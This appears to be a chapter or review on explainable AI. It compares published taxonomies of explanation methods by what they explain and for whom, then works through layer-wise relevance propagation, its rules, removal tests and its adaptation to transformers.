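In this scheme, satisfaction with an explanation is evidence about the information, and correct predictions are evidence of understanding. Reliance, better decisions and successful challenges fall under the desiderata. According to Paterakis and colleagues, user studies with non-experts typically measure task performance, trust calibration, or self-reported understanding and trust. That list doesn't include contesting a decision, despite its importance in European law.

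Testing several links helps locate a failure. Suppose loan officers make no better decisions after receiving explanations. If they also cannot predict the model's outputs, the explanations may be wrong or too hard to use. If they can predict the outputs well, a better heatmap is unlikely to help, and the lender should check whether the officers have the time and authority to override the model.

### Intended, claimed and measured effects

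A statement about what a method does for its users can describe an intended, claimed or measured effect. The intended effect is what the method's author designed it to achieve, the claimed effect is what somebody says it achieves, and the measured effect is what a study with users found. Many papers state the intended and claimed effects without measuring the effect on users.

Langer and colleagues collected more than 100 publications that call for explainability to satisfy a particular desideratum. Most offered no evidence that explainability does so. For trust, the most popular desideratum, more than 60 sources linked it to explainability without testing the link. Two reported supporting evidence, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive.

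Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched more widely for tests with people. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database, 253 of which had terms in their titles or abstracts that suggested human involvement in evaluation. They read these 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 included a test of the paper's method with people, or 0.7% of the 18,254.

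That percentage is probably much too low. The search looked for a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "test", "evaluation" or "feedback", but not "study", so it would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. But they also cite a review of 300 papers from leading conferences in which one in five had evaluated with users, which would still leave most claims untested.

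They read the smaller group more closely and found that 109 of the 237 relevant papers that seemed to promise human evaluation contained none. Some researchers said their method was explainable by design and so needed no test. Others compared their method's output with labels that people had supplied, which can show that an explanation resembles a human one but not that it helps anybody. Many of the researchers who did involve people asked them little more than whether they found the method explainable, which measures perceived understanding at best.

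### Disclosing and clarifying

Verhagen and colleagues describe the effect of explanation differently, by the kind of information a system shares. They consider autonomous agents that work in teams with people. They use "transparency" to mean that an agent discloses facts about itself, such as its goals, beliefs, decisions or intended users, which answers questions about what the system is doing. They use "explainability" to mean that the agent clarifies those facts by giving their causes and connecting them with one another, which answers questions about how and why.

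The framework has three classes of system. An incomprehensible system discloses nothing that its user could interpret. Disclosure makes a system interpretable, which here means that users can draw their own conclusions about it, with some effort and a risk of error. This sense of "interpretable" differs from the one in "interpretable by design". Clarification then makes the system understandable, which means that users know how the disclosed facts are related.

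In their main example, a robot and a human search a collapsed house on a rescue mission. The robot's sensors have detected two trapped people in the kitchen. If the robot heads there without saying anything, the human cannot understand its behaviour. If it says that they should search the kitchen, the human can infer that it has detected something urgent, but has to guess what. If it adds that its sensors show two trapped people, the human knows why they should search there.

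Verhagen and colleagues connect these stages with what the teammate can do. Disclosure is enough for control and direction: the teammate can overrule the robot and choose the basement, or accept the plan and send the robot in first to check that the kitchen is safe. Clarification adds four abilities:

- contesting the decision, for example by asking about a baby trapped in the basement;
- predicting that the robot will go wherever it perceives people;
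- verifying that its reasoning makes sense;
- tracing the decision back to the sensor reading.

The two lists are less distinct than this suggests. A teammate who knows about the baby can object as soon as the robot says it is going to the kitchen, although knowing the robot's reason helps them weigh two lives against one. A robot that announced the next three rooms on its route would be predictable without giving any reasons. Clarification seems to strengthen these abilities rather than create them. Verhagen and colleagues present the connections as assumptions to be tested in experiments.

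They propose two ways of testing them. One asks people how far they agree with statements such as "I feel like I can predict the system's next action", which measures only perceived predictability. The other pauses a simulated mission and asks people which room the robot will search next. The second test is better, especially because, as they acknowledge, their framework leaves out users who falsely believe that they understand. A false but convincing reason could score well on the questionnaire.

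The distinction between disclosing and clarifying is independent of the one between local and global. The robot can disclose a single decision or a general goal, such as saving all children first. It can also clarify either one, and it would clarify the goal by adding that children are the most vulnerable.

However, the framework classifies systems, not explanation methods. An LRP heatmap would perhaps count as partial clarification, since it relates an output to its inputs, but the framework has no rule for deciding this. A system's class also depends on the user, because Verhagen and colleagues define interpretability and understandability as subjective and dependent on background knowledge. The same robot might be understandable to a trained firefighter but only interpretable to a volunteer.

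### Why the algorithm does not settle the effect

Verhagen and colleagues suggest that a rescue drone should give its operator information without reasons when the operator is under time pressure, and explain its reasons when things are calmer. The drone could compute the same reasons in both situations, but the operator could use them only in the calmer one. Langer and colleagues note that technical detail can help an expert developer but hinder a novice. *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?* (2021) adds that people who know little about AI may not understand even an accurate account of how a model produced its output.

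An explanation's effect depends on the task as much as on the audience. The slopes at (2, 1) led the same applicant to a correct prediction for (2, 1.5) and a wrong one for (2, 4), so an experimenter could make the explanation look excellent or useless by choosing the test inputs. Because the effect depends on the method, the audience and the task together, a taxonomy that gives each method a single effect leaves out the audience and the task.

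The algorithm rules out some effects because it limits what information the user receives. Sokol and Flach note that LIME shows how important a factor was in one case but cannot quantify its effect precisely enough to guide the user's future actions. A refused applicant could not work out from LIME alone how much debt to repay. Yet LIME's inventors also asked participants to improve a classifier using its explanations, which is another form of correction. Whether LIME supports correction therefore depends on the user and what they want to correct.

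A taxonomy can still record the effect that a method's designer intended, as long as it labels that effect as intended. Sokol and Flach's fact sheets work roughly like this, with separate entries for a method's function, audience and validation. In their sheet for LIME, the main function is to make a prediction more transparent, though people with enough background knowledge can also use LIME to debug a model. The audience doesn't need to know about machine learning, but for tabular data it should know the subject well enough to interpret the features. Evidence from user studies goes under validation, where readers can compare it with the stated function.

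"Transparency" is a weak entry because it does not specify what anyone will be able to do. "Helps loan officers notice when a score rests on irrelevant data" is better because it names an audience and a task, and a study could show it to be false.

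## Published schemes that cross two axes

A grid of objects against purposes would let someone who knows what they want explained, and for what purpose, look up which methods to consider. Several authors have drawn such a grid or supplied parts of one. They largely agree about the object axis but disagree about the other. Verhagen and colleagues use disclosing and clarifying for the second axis, while others have used levels of analysis, types of user or standards of quality.

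### Four kinds of explanation

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, drew the most complete of these grids, arguing that people use the word "explanation" for several different things. One axis runs from particular to general and follows the philosopher Carl Hempel's distinction between explaining a particular fact and explaining a regularity. The other runs from mechanistic to social. It builds on the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for describing information-processing systems: the task, the procedure that carries it out and the physical machinery that runs the procedure. Yao counts all three as mechanistic and adds a social level for a model's role among people.

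| | Mechanistic | Social |
|---|---|---|
| Particular | Diagnostic: what in the model contributed to this output? Saliency maps, LIME, Shapley values | Explication: can this person understand the output or its explanation? Interface design, what-if tools, a questionnaire on how understandable explanations are |
| General | Expectation: how does the model tend to behave? Interpretable models, robustness, removing bias from datasets | Role: is it acceptable to use a model for this job? Human review, risk mitigation, regulation |

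In the lending example, a diagnostic explanation would answer the refused applicant's question, and an expectation explanation would answer the auditor's. Explication would make the score understandable to the applicant. A role explanation would justify using a model for loan decisions at all, perhaps by noting that an officer reviews every refusal.

Methods in the same cell can disagree. A saliency map is a heatmap of how strongly the output responds to small changes in each input. At (2, 1) in the example network, the slopes used to make it are 3 for x1 and −1 for x2. LIME gives x2 a coefficient anywhere from 0 to almost −1, depending on the chosen weights. Shapley values divide the score among the inputs by averaging each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. If an absent input counts as zero, x1 contributes 6 when added first and 4 when added second,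 so its Shapley value is 5. x2 contributes 1 when added first and −1 when added second, so its value is 0. Setting x2 to zero raises the score from 5 to 6, so a user would be wrong to read that Shapley value of 0 as "no influence".

Yao puts interpretable models under expectation because people can tell from their structure what to expect before seeing any output. Yao's example is the neural additive model, which adds up separate contributions from the inputs, so its users need not worry about unexpected interactions. In the example network, the inputs do interact. It returns 3 at (1, 0), 1 at (0, 1) and 0 at (0, 0), so an additive model with those scores would return 4 at (1, 1), but the network returns 2. The placement is sensible for additive models but too narrow for small decision trees, which people can also use to see why a particular applicant failed.

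The social column fits the grid less well. "Particular" means a particular output in the mechanistic column but a particular person in the social one. An auditor reading a description of the whole model also needs to understand that description, and the grid has no separate place for this. Some entries are not explanation methods. Removing bias from a dataset changes the model, and a regulation constrains its use. They appear because Yao sees explanation as a way of finding where to intervene.

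### Sorting explanations by how to judge them

Yao sorts explainability methods by the standard they should meet, whereas most taxonomies sort them by descriptive features, such as whether they run after training, work on any kind of model or produce pictures. Yao derives the standard from the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, in which, roughly, X causes Y if manipulating X changes Y or its probability. Since explanations identify causes, they show people what to change, and people can judge an explanation by whether the change has the effect they wanted.

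Where to intervene depends on the cell. A developer works on the trained model to get a different output and changes the architecture to get broad guarantees. A designer who wants to help someone understand changes the presentation, for instance by contrasting the outcome with an alternative. If the model does not fit its social role, the organisation may need to add human controllers or new operating procedures instead of changing the model.

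The best argument for this approach is that faithfulness and understanding need different tests. Newton's laws, for example, are less accurate than relativity but easier to understand, so physics teachers start with them. Interviews can test whether patients understand a heatmap's highlighting, but checking whether the highlighted pixels affected the output requires an experiment, such as deleting them. An evaluator can't tell from the label "local, post-hoc, visual" which of these tests to run.

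Yao leaves measures for the four kinds to future work. The intervention also has to be specified. For example, the heatmap that highlights x2 at (1, 2) passes a test with small changes but fails one that sets x2 to zero. Yao makes a similar point, that people who ask for an explanation must make clear which contrast they have in mind. Someone who asks why a model labels images as it does may want to know which features mattered, or how the labels were distributed in the data.

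None of the four kinds can replace another, but they depend on one another:

- Explication needs an accurate diagnostic explanation behind it, or people will understand something false.
- Expectations about a model need diagnostic checks that it works as designed, and they also have to be understandable to their audience.
- A role explanation may need both understandable outputs and reliable generalisations, but these are not enough to show that the model should have the job.

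Yao compares this to a patient who receives the wrong prescription. Confirming that the prescriber was a trained doctor shows they were entitled to prescribe, but not whether they misjudged the case or relied on a faulty instrument.

One goal can therefore require several kinds of explanation. Yao matches accountability for bad outcomes with diagnostic and role explanations, and well-placed trust with explication and expectation. Another recommendation is to call saliency maps and similar tools "AI Model Diagnostics", so that people don't give them too much authority. These tools are like a flight recorder, which shows what state a plane was in, but air crash investigators also look at the crew, the maintenance and the operating procedures. The new name would suit developers' tools, but a lender would still owe a refused applicant the diagnosis in a form they can use.

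The mechanistic–social axis is only partly an axis of effects, because explication alone requires a change in the person who receives the explanation. It still helps decide which claims need testing with people. Such a test is needed for a claim that a heatmap helps patients understand, but not for a claim that it identifies the pixels behind an output.

### The question a method answers and the use people have for it

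Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe explanations by recipient, information content and role. They list four types of content:

- what the model has learned, such as a generated picture of its typical "car";
- individual predictions, where they put LRP;
- the model's overall behaviour, where they put spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups many heatmaps by similarity;
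- representative examples from the training data.

Training examples do not belong in this list, because they are a form of explanation and could help explain either one output or the whole model.

Under "role", Samek and Müller separate the question a method answers from how people use the answer. A method might explain why the model returned a particular output, what evidence supports another class, or why the model chose "car" rather than "truck". They say that LRP can answer all of these questions. People might use the answers to verify a prediction, improve the model, make it smaller, certify it or meet a legal duty.

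This separation is valuable because a correct answer can be useless for the user's purpose. The slopes at (2, 1) correctly show how the score responds to small changes, but someone who wants to know how much each input contributes to the score of 5 needs a different method. Samek and Müller make the same objection to sensitivity analysis, that it explains a change in the prediction rather than the prediction itself.

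What is explained depends partly on who receives the explanation. In the paper's medical example, the patient might learn that their blood sugar is too high, while the doctor might see an unusual relation between several blood values. A hospital or a regulator would probably prefer patterns across many patients. The paper also describes a benefit of explaining decisions to patients who cannot check them, which is that people feel better when they are included in the process. Making patients feel included is a legitimate aim, but a false explanation could achieve it just as well.

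Means-end epistemology, a branch of philosophy that judges methods of inquiry by whether they serve a given aim, offers one way to connect Samek and Müller's facets, which they do not combine into a grid. Applied to explanation, it distinguishes the topic (what to explain), the stakeholder (to whom), the instrument (how) and the goal (why). The topic and the stakeholder determine what the explanation has to convey. The instrument is used to convey this content in order to achieve the goal, so an explanation can fail either by not conveying the content or by conveying it without achieving the goal.

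Suppose the applicant at (1, 2) learns that raising x2 by 1 would bring their score up to the cut-off of 4. This is true of the model and easy to understand, so the instrument suits both the topic and the stakeholder. The explanation may also help the applicant dispute the refusal. But it may fail if the goal is to get the loan next time, because x1 and x2 may be connected in ways the model ignores. For example, if raising x2 to 3 uses up all of the applicant's x1, they end up at (0, 3), where the score is still 3. The applicant needs to know how their own finances work, which is a different topic, so a better method for finding counterfactuals in the model would not help.

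It is also not enough to know who the stakeholder is. The same applicant might first want to know the reasons for the refusal and later, out of curiosity, how the whole system works.

### Explanations for users and for developers

Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Explain to Question not to Justify*, group the many purposes of explanation into two kinds, which they call BLUE XAI and RED XAI. BLUE XAI concerns responsible models, legal issues, trust and ethics. It serves customers, patients and other lay users, mostly while the model is in use, and its explanations should be simple. RED XAI concerns research, exploration and debugging. It serves developers and other experts, mostly during training, and its explanations should be faithful to the model and the data, even if that makes them complex. The colours also refer to security exercises, in which a blue team defends a computer system and a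 red team attacks it.

The scheme has no separate axis for the object being explained, but the two cultures tend to focus on different objects. BLUE work centres on a decision about one person, and RED work on whether the model performs well on all parts of the data. An auditor who checks a credit model for discrimination fits neither culture neatly, because Biecek and Samek list auditing under RED and fairness under BLUE. They expect such cases but argue for only two cultures because people can remember and apply them more easily than a long list of stakeholders.

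The distinction affects how one should judge a heatmap. In medical imaging, researchers often check whether the highlighted area matches the tumour that an expert has outlined. A mismatch could mean that the explanation is bad, or that it is accurate and the model is relying on the wrong part of the image. A developer would want to know about the second problem, even if the heatmap only confused the patient.

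Biecek and Samek also argue that not every new method needs a user study. If only developers will see an explanation, testing it on the public proves little, and testing a tool for expert radiologists on inexperienced students could mislead. They would judge a method by whether it measurably benefits its actual users. Their argument supports choosing participants carefully, but not skipping the test, because developers can also misread a heatmap.

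"Explain to Question not to Justify" is less convincing in its reply to Rudin. It says that her case against explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions applies to BLUE aims, where an explanation may hide or justify a bad model. But an unfaithful explanation can also lead a developer to look for the wrong fault. Unlike a refused applicant, though, the developer can change the model and see whether the fault disappears.

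Biecek and Samek also mention a set of models that perform about equally well but work differently, an object of explanation that the usual axis leaves out. One of their figures shows how a patient's predicted risk of death varies with age and other illnesses in five models fitted to the same Covid-19 data. If these relationships differ between models, an explanation of any one model is weak evidence about the disease.

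### What newer frameworks add and drop

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) proposes that designers ask who needs an explanation, what it should explain and how to deliver it. It divides users into four groups: developers, operators such as doctors, validators such as auditors, and the subjects of decisions. This list is close to the one by Langer and colleagues. Søgaard, whose earlier grid left out what methods are for, is a co-author.

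To classify what a method explains, the scheme keeps the local–global axis and adds three others: whether the method shows a model's behaviour or its internal mechanisms, whether it works only on certain models, and how much computation it needs. The computation axis is useful because LIME may have to run a model hundreds of times to explain one output. The scheme focuses on post-hoc methods, so it leaves out models that are interpretable by design.

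| Method | Object | Best-fit users in Dhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based attribution, including LRP | Single output | Developers, validators |
| Simple imitations of the model, including LIME and Shapley values | Either | Developers, validators |
| Counterfactuals | Single output | Operators, validators, subjects |
| Probing (testing what information a model's internal activity contains) | Whole model | Validators |
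| Circuit tracing (finding groups of internal units that work together) | Whole model | Developers |
| Sparse autoencoders (splitting internal activity into simpler features) | Whole model | Developers |

These matches don't fully agree with the accompanying text, where Dhar and colleagues say that local methods suit operators and subjects better. LRP is local, but they assign it to developers and validators, probably because it needs access to the model's internals, which subjects rarely have. Their worked example also differs from the table. They choose Shapley values for a clinician deciding whether to intervene when a model predicts that a heart patient will return to hospital within 30 days. They expect a ranked bar chart to make the values usable for someone who doesn't know how the method works. Since presentation can make a method suit a different audience, they are right to call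 the matches starting points rather than recommendations.

The two grids also use the word "mechanistic" differently. Yao calls saliency maps mechanistic because they concern the model and not its social setting. Dhar and colleagues call the same family of methods behavioural because they relate inputs to outputs without describing how the model works internally. Both usages are reasonable, but readers who combine the grids without noticing the difference will misplace most heatmaps.

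In *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2025) rate explainability methods for large language models on three dimensions instead of assigning each method to one cell. The dimensions of their framework, TAXAL, are how well people understand an explanation, how useful it is in practice and how faithful it is to the model. They mention the local–global distinction as background but leave it out of the ratings.

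| Method | Understanding | Practical use | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based or attention-based attribution | Medium | High | Medium |
| Shapley values, LIME | Medium | High | High |
| Counterfactuals | Medium | Medium | High |
| Models built on human-readable concepts, neural additive models | High | Medium | High |
| Step-by-step reasoning in text | High | High | Medium |

Rating every method on every dimension avoids forcing methods into single categories. But the ratings are illustrative and do not come from an experiment, so they are best treated as hypotheses. None of them is "low". Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues rate LIME and Shapley values high for faithfulness, although they warn elsewhere that both may misrepresent the model's reasoning. They rate step-by-step reasoning as medium, although they call its causal tracing weak in another table.

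Zhong's (2026) General Framework for Generating Explanations (*GFGE*) classifies the operations within a method rather than the method as a whole. Each operation can have one of five roles. It can interpret the data, interpret the model, interpret the output, carry out extra post-hoc analysis, or assemble the result for its audience. Reading a rule that the model itself uses counts as interpreting the model, whereas fitting a second model that imitates the first to obtain a rule counts as post-hoc analysis. LRP uses the model's structure, but its calculation of contributions counts as post-hoc analysis.

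In this framework, whether an explanation is local or global depends on the question and the evidence, so the same method can contribute to both kinds. Each claim also has a record of its source, scope, assumptions and limitations. The record for the slopes at (2, 1) would include the condition that x1 exceeds x2, which the applicant who mispredicted the score at (2, 4) needed to know. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) points out that users may already have concluded more than an explanation supports, without noticing.

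Zhong makes no claim about effects. Fitting a method into the framework does not show that the method is correct, faithful, understood or useful. One person coded three methods for the comparison with two other frameworks, so nobody yet knows whether other analysts would assign the same roles.

### Why the labels overlap

*A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) examined eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found four ways of building a taxonomy. Some taxonomies sort methods by functioning, meaning how a method gets its information, for instance by altering inputs or exploiting the model's structure. Others sort by result, such as importance scores, imitation models or examples. A conceptual taxonomy has several separate dimensions, such as local versus global and before versus after training. A mixed taxonomy puts categories from the other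 three side by side.

Speith mainly objects that authors present overlapping categories as mutually exclusive. The mixed taxonomies typically end in four categories: explanation by simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. LIME fits all four because it builds a simple model of one output, and that model yields importance scores that a designer can display as a picture. Speith recommends mixed taxonomies to newcomers because they cover so much, but also warns that their layout is highly misleading. The warning seems more important, since newcomers are least able to spot the overlap.

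Some papers appear to disagree only because they classify methods along different dimensions. Three of the reviewed papers label LRP "pixel-based", "leveraging structure" and "visual" respectively, and all three labels can be true at once. Other disagreements come from the names of the categories. McDermid and colleagues call DeepLIFT, a method that compares an input with a reference, perturbation-based, and integrated gradients, which adds up slopes along a path between two inputs, gradient-based. Samek and Müller put integrated gradients under local perturbations, but that category explicitly includes methods that use gradients, so the two papers disagree less about integrated gradients than their labels suggest.

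Speith proposes three remedies. The first is a combined taxonomy that keeps functioning, result, scope and output format as separate dimensions and allows a method to have several labels within one dimension. The second is a searchable database of methods classified this way. The third is a decision tree of questions that leads users to a suitable type of method, with several routes to the same type.

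Separate dimensions would remove much of the overlap, but no dimension in the combined taxonomy records what an explanation does for its user. Output format is only a rough substitute, because the same heatmap can help a developer and mislead a patient. The decision tree comes closer, since it could begin with the user's purpose. A column for users helps only if its entries differ. Paterakis and colleagues include one in one of their tables, but the entry is "All" for both local and global post-hoc methods.

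### Object against intended effect

The table below shows methods by what they explain and which of the six effects a user might want from them. Entries that begin with a name come from that source, though matching the source's wording to the six effects takes some interpretation. Entries marked "inferred" do not come from any of these sources, and "none" means these authors suggest no method for that cell. All the effects are intended rather than measured.

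Samek and Müller list LRP among explanations that help people verify predictions and trust the system. Dhar and colleagues assign it to developers, whose goals include debugging, and to validators.

These frameworks list no separate purpose for deep Taylor decomposition. Samek and Müller treat it as a theory that LRP's backward pass fits into, so its entries are based on those for LRP. This may be wrong, because a derivation might mainly serve researchers who want to know whether LRP's rules are justified.

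Interpretable models belong under the whole model, following Yao. They also have inferred entries under single outputs, because people can follow one case through a decision tree. Speith notes that this may be possible even when the tree is too large to understand as a whole.

| Intended effect | Single output | Whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the model | None | Yao: interpretable models |
| Spot errors | Yao: saliency maps, LIME, Shapley values. Dhar and colleagues: LRP. Inferred: deep Taylor decomposition | Samek and Müller: grouped heatmaps (SpRAy). Dhar and colleagues: circuit tracing, sparse autoencoders |
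| Rely on outputs appropriately | Samek and Müller: LRP. Inferred: deep Taylor decomposition, one path through a decision tree | Yao: robustness guarantees |
| Make better decisions | Dhar and colleagues: Shapley values for a clinician | None |
| Contest or correct an output | Dhar and colleagues: counterfactuals. Inferred: one path through a decision tree | Inferred: the published rules of an interpretable model |
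| Feel satisfied | Samek and Müller: simple explanations for patients | None |

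## Layer-wise relevance propagation: an explanation of one output

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is one of the methods that published taxonomies label inconsistently. It starts from one output score and divides it among the inputs, working backwards through the network layer by layer.

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP to explain how an image's pixels contribute to its classification. LRP gives each pixel a relevance score, which is positive if the pixel is evidence for the class and negative if it is evidence against it.

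### How the backward pass works

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Run the network forward on the input and keep the value of every unit.
2. Set the relevance of the output to its score.
3. Divide each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions.
4. Add up the shares that each lower unit receives. The total is its relevance.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each layer and stop at the inputs.

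The contribution of unit i to unit j, written zij, is the value of i multiplied by the weight on the connection between them. The total zj is the sum of these contributions plus the unit's bias, a constant that some units add whatever their inputs are. Under the basic rule, unit i receives this share of unit j's relevance Rj:

R(i←j) = (zij / zj) · Rj

At the input (2, 1), the example network has h1 = 3, h2 = 1 and f = 5. The backward pass goes as follows:

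| Unit | Its relevance | Contributions to it | Shares it passes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 5 | h1: 3, h2: 2 | h1: 3, h2: 2 |
| h1 | 3 | x1: 2, x2: 1 | x1: 2, x2: 1 |
| h2 | 2 | x1: 2, x2: −1 | x1: 4, x2: −2 |

So the relevance of x1 is 2 + 4 = 6, and that of x2 is 1 − 2 = −1. The value of h2 is 1 because x1 adds 2 and x2 subtracts 1. Since x1 contributes twice h2's value, it receives twice h2's relevance of 2, which is 4.

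The relevance scores in each layer add up to the output, as conservation requires:

f(x) = sum over hidden units = sum over inputs

5 = 3 + 2 = 6 + (−1)

Bach and colleagues define LRP by this kind of requirement, not by a single formula, but they warn that scores can satisfy it and still be meaningless. If we divided h2's relevance in proportion to the absolute sizes of the contributions, 2 and 1, the final scores would be about 3.33 for x1 and 1.67 for x2. These also add up to 5, but a reader would wrongly conclude from x2's positive score that x2 raised h2.

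An input must also be nonzero to receive relevance. At (2, 0), the slope for x2 is still −1, but x2 contributes nothing to either hidden unit, so its relevance is zero. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) presents this as an advantage over sensitivity analysis, which scores a feature of a linear model by its weight alone, even if the feature is absent.

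The drawback is that the explanation depends on how engineers code the data. If a lender codes a clean payment history as 0, that history cannot receive relevance, but it can if the lender codes it as −1. Bach and colleagues coded white pixels as −1 in their experiments with handwritten digits so that blank areas could also receive relevance. The gap at the top of an open "4" then counted strongly for "4" and against "9".

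### When LRP equals gradient times input

The slopes of the example network at (2, 1) are 3 and −1. Multiplying each by its input gives 3·2 = 6 and −1·1 = −1, which are exactly the LRP scores. To see why, write the relevance of each unit as its value a times some factor c, so that Rj = aj·cj. The basic rule then becomes

ci = sum over j of wij · (aj / zj) · cj

where wij is the weight from unit i to unit j. For a ReLU unit, aj / zj is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not, which is also the slope of ReLU. The formula is therefore the chain rule that software uses to calculate gradients, and c is the gradient.

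The equality holds when all hidden units use ReLU and the basic rule applies in every layer. It fails for units with a curved function such as tanh, because aj / zj then differs from the slope. Biases do not affect the equality, but they can break conservation. Suppose a unit receives contributions of 2 and 1 and adds a bias of −1, so that its value is 2. If its relevance is also 2, it passes back 2 and 1, a total of 3, which is 1 more than it had.

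On a ReLU network, then, the basic rule gives the same result as gradient times input and shares its weaknesses, mainly noise. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), Samek, Montavon and colleagues gave the image classifier VGG-16 successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score itself, so a heatmap based on the gradient would differ between frames that look almost the same.

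### The epsilon, alpha-beta and gamma rules

Other rules change how a unit divides its relevance. The epsilon rule adds a constant ε to the size of the denominator:

R(i←j) = zij / (zj ± ε) · Rj

The constant ε has the same sign as zj, so adding it keeps the denominator away from zero when the total zj is small. At (2, 1.9), for instance, h2 is 0.1, so the basic rule gives its inputs 20 and −19 times its relevance. Adding ε shrinks these extreme shares, but it also absorbs some of the relevance, and a very large ε absorbs nearly all of it.

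The alpha-beta rule, which also comes from Bach and colleagues, treats positive and negative contributions separately:

R(i←j) = (α · zij⁺ / zj⁺ + β · zij⁻ / zj⁻) · Rj, where α + β = 1

Here zj⁺ is the total of the positive contributions and zj⁻ the total of the negative ones. The two totals cannot cancel each other out, and the user decides how much the negative contributions count. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 ignores them. An input that lowered a unit's value receives negative relevance only if β is negative, as with α = 2 and β = −1.

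Montavon, Binder and colleagues, in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, described the gamma rule, which favours positive contributions but keeps the negative ones. It increases each positive weight by a factor of 1 + γ before dividing the relevance:

R(i←j) = ai · (wij + γ·wij⁺) / (sum over all inputs i of the same expression) · Rj

With γ = 0, this is the basic rule. As γ grows, the negative weights matter less and less.

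The table shows what each rule does at (2, 1) when it replaces the basic rule in the last step, from the hidden units to the inputs. ε = 1 is far larger than usual, but it makes the loss visible.

| Rule in the last step | Relevance of x1 | Relevance of x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 3.5 | −0.25 | 3.25 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 4.67 | 0.33 | 5 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

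The sign for x2 depends on the rule, so for the same network and input, a heatmap would show x2 as evidence against the score under the first two rules and as evidence for it under the last two. No row correctly predicts the effect of setting each input to zero in turn. Setting x2 to zero raises the score by 1, as the basic rule suggests. Setting x1 to zero lowers it by 4, which matches the alpha-beta scores but not the basic rule's 6.

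In practice, people use different rules in different layers. Samek and colleagues recommend the gamma rule for the lower convolutional layers of an image network, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture, and the basic or epsilon rule for other layers. They show that the gamma rule works like a smoothed version of the chain rule, so it reduces the noise in the gradient. But as the example shows, smoothing can also turn evidence against a score into evidence for it. Using such rules in every layer is also risky because some of them produce heatmaps that barely depend on the network's later layers.

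An LRP heatmap should therefore come with the rule and settings for each layer.

### Removal tests

Several rules can conserve relevance and still assign it differently, so researchers usually compare them with a removal test, also called pixel-flipping. They delete the inputs from most to least relevant and record the model's output score after each deletion. If the score falls quickly, the explanation has probably identified inputs that the model relies on.

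Bach and colleagues ran an early version of this test on 1,011 handwritten threes and 983 fours. The network's score for the correct digit fell sharply when they reversed the colour of the most relevant pixels first, but very slowly when they started with the pixels whose relevance was closest to zero. Reversing highly relevant blank pixels turned threes into eights. A test that only checked whether the heatmap covered the ink would have counted those blank pixels as mistakes.

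They acknowledge that digits slightly favour their method, because a network can learn them well and probably recognises them by shapes similar to those people use. Digits also make deletion easy, because nearly every pixel is black or white. Deletion is harder in a photograph, where a grey patch might hide a flower but not a grey road.

Samek and colleagues therefore filled in deleted pixels from their surroundings when they tested two photograph classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They compared LRP with integrated gradients and with occlusion, which covers one patch at a time and measures the drop in the score. All three did much better than random deletion. The score initially fell fastest with integrated gradients. But removing 10% of the pixels from a picture of a dog eliminated most of the classifier's score, although the dog still looked almost intact.

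Samek and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients identified the pixels to which the network was most sensitive, and that altering those pixels in effect produced an adversarial example, an image changed just enough to fool a classifier. LRP and occlusion removed the visible evidence more steadily. A steep curve can therefore reflect either a good explanation or a weakness in the network.

Removal tests are also limited because they use only the order of the scores. In the small network, all four rules in the table rank x1 above x2, so they all give the same curve, which starts at 5 and falls to 1 without x1 and to 0 without either input. The test therefore cannot show here whether x2 counts for or against the output. A good result supports the claim that a heatmap has found the important inputs, but gives less support to its exact numbers and colours.

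### Adapting LRP to transformers

The rules above suit networks whose units add up weighted inputs. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also multiply computed quantities together and rescale them. In a transformer's attention step, each position in the text collects information from other positions. A function called softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the network multiplies these weights by values from the other positions.

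Gradient times input gives scores that don't add up to the output of these steps. If an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 6, the product is 3, but gradient times input gives 3 to the weight and another 3 to the value, for a total of 6. For normalisation, which divides a list of numbers by their overall size, the scores add up to zero because doubling all the numbers leaves the result unchanged.

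Achtibat and colleagues addressed both problems in 2024 with AttnLRP. Its rule for multiplication gives half the relevance to each factor, so the weight and the value in the example would get 1.5 each. In normalisation, the relevance passes through unchanged, as if the divisor were a constant. For the softmax, Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, restate the rule as

Ri(input) = xi · (Ri(output) − si · sum of all R(output))

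where xi is a score going into the softmax and si is the weight coming out. This rule does not conserve relevance. If all the incoming scores are zero, for example, they receive no relevance, whatever the weights had. AttnLRP gives up strict conservation in exchange for scores that do well in removal tests.

Software for AttnLRP needed a specially adapted copy of each model it supported. Lee and Millan Arias wrote DynamicLRP to avoid this. It assigns a rule to each basic operation, such as addition or matrix multiplication, instead of to each type of layer. Standard software keeps only the numbers it needs for gradients. The gradient of a sum a + b does not depend on a or b, so the software discards both, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP postpones the division until it has recovered the missing numbers from operations further back.

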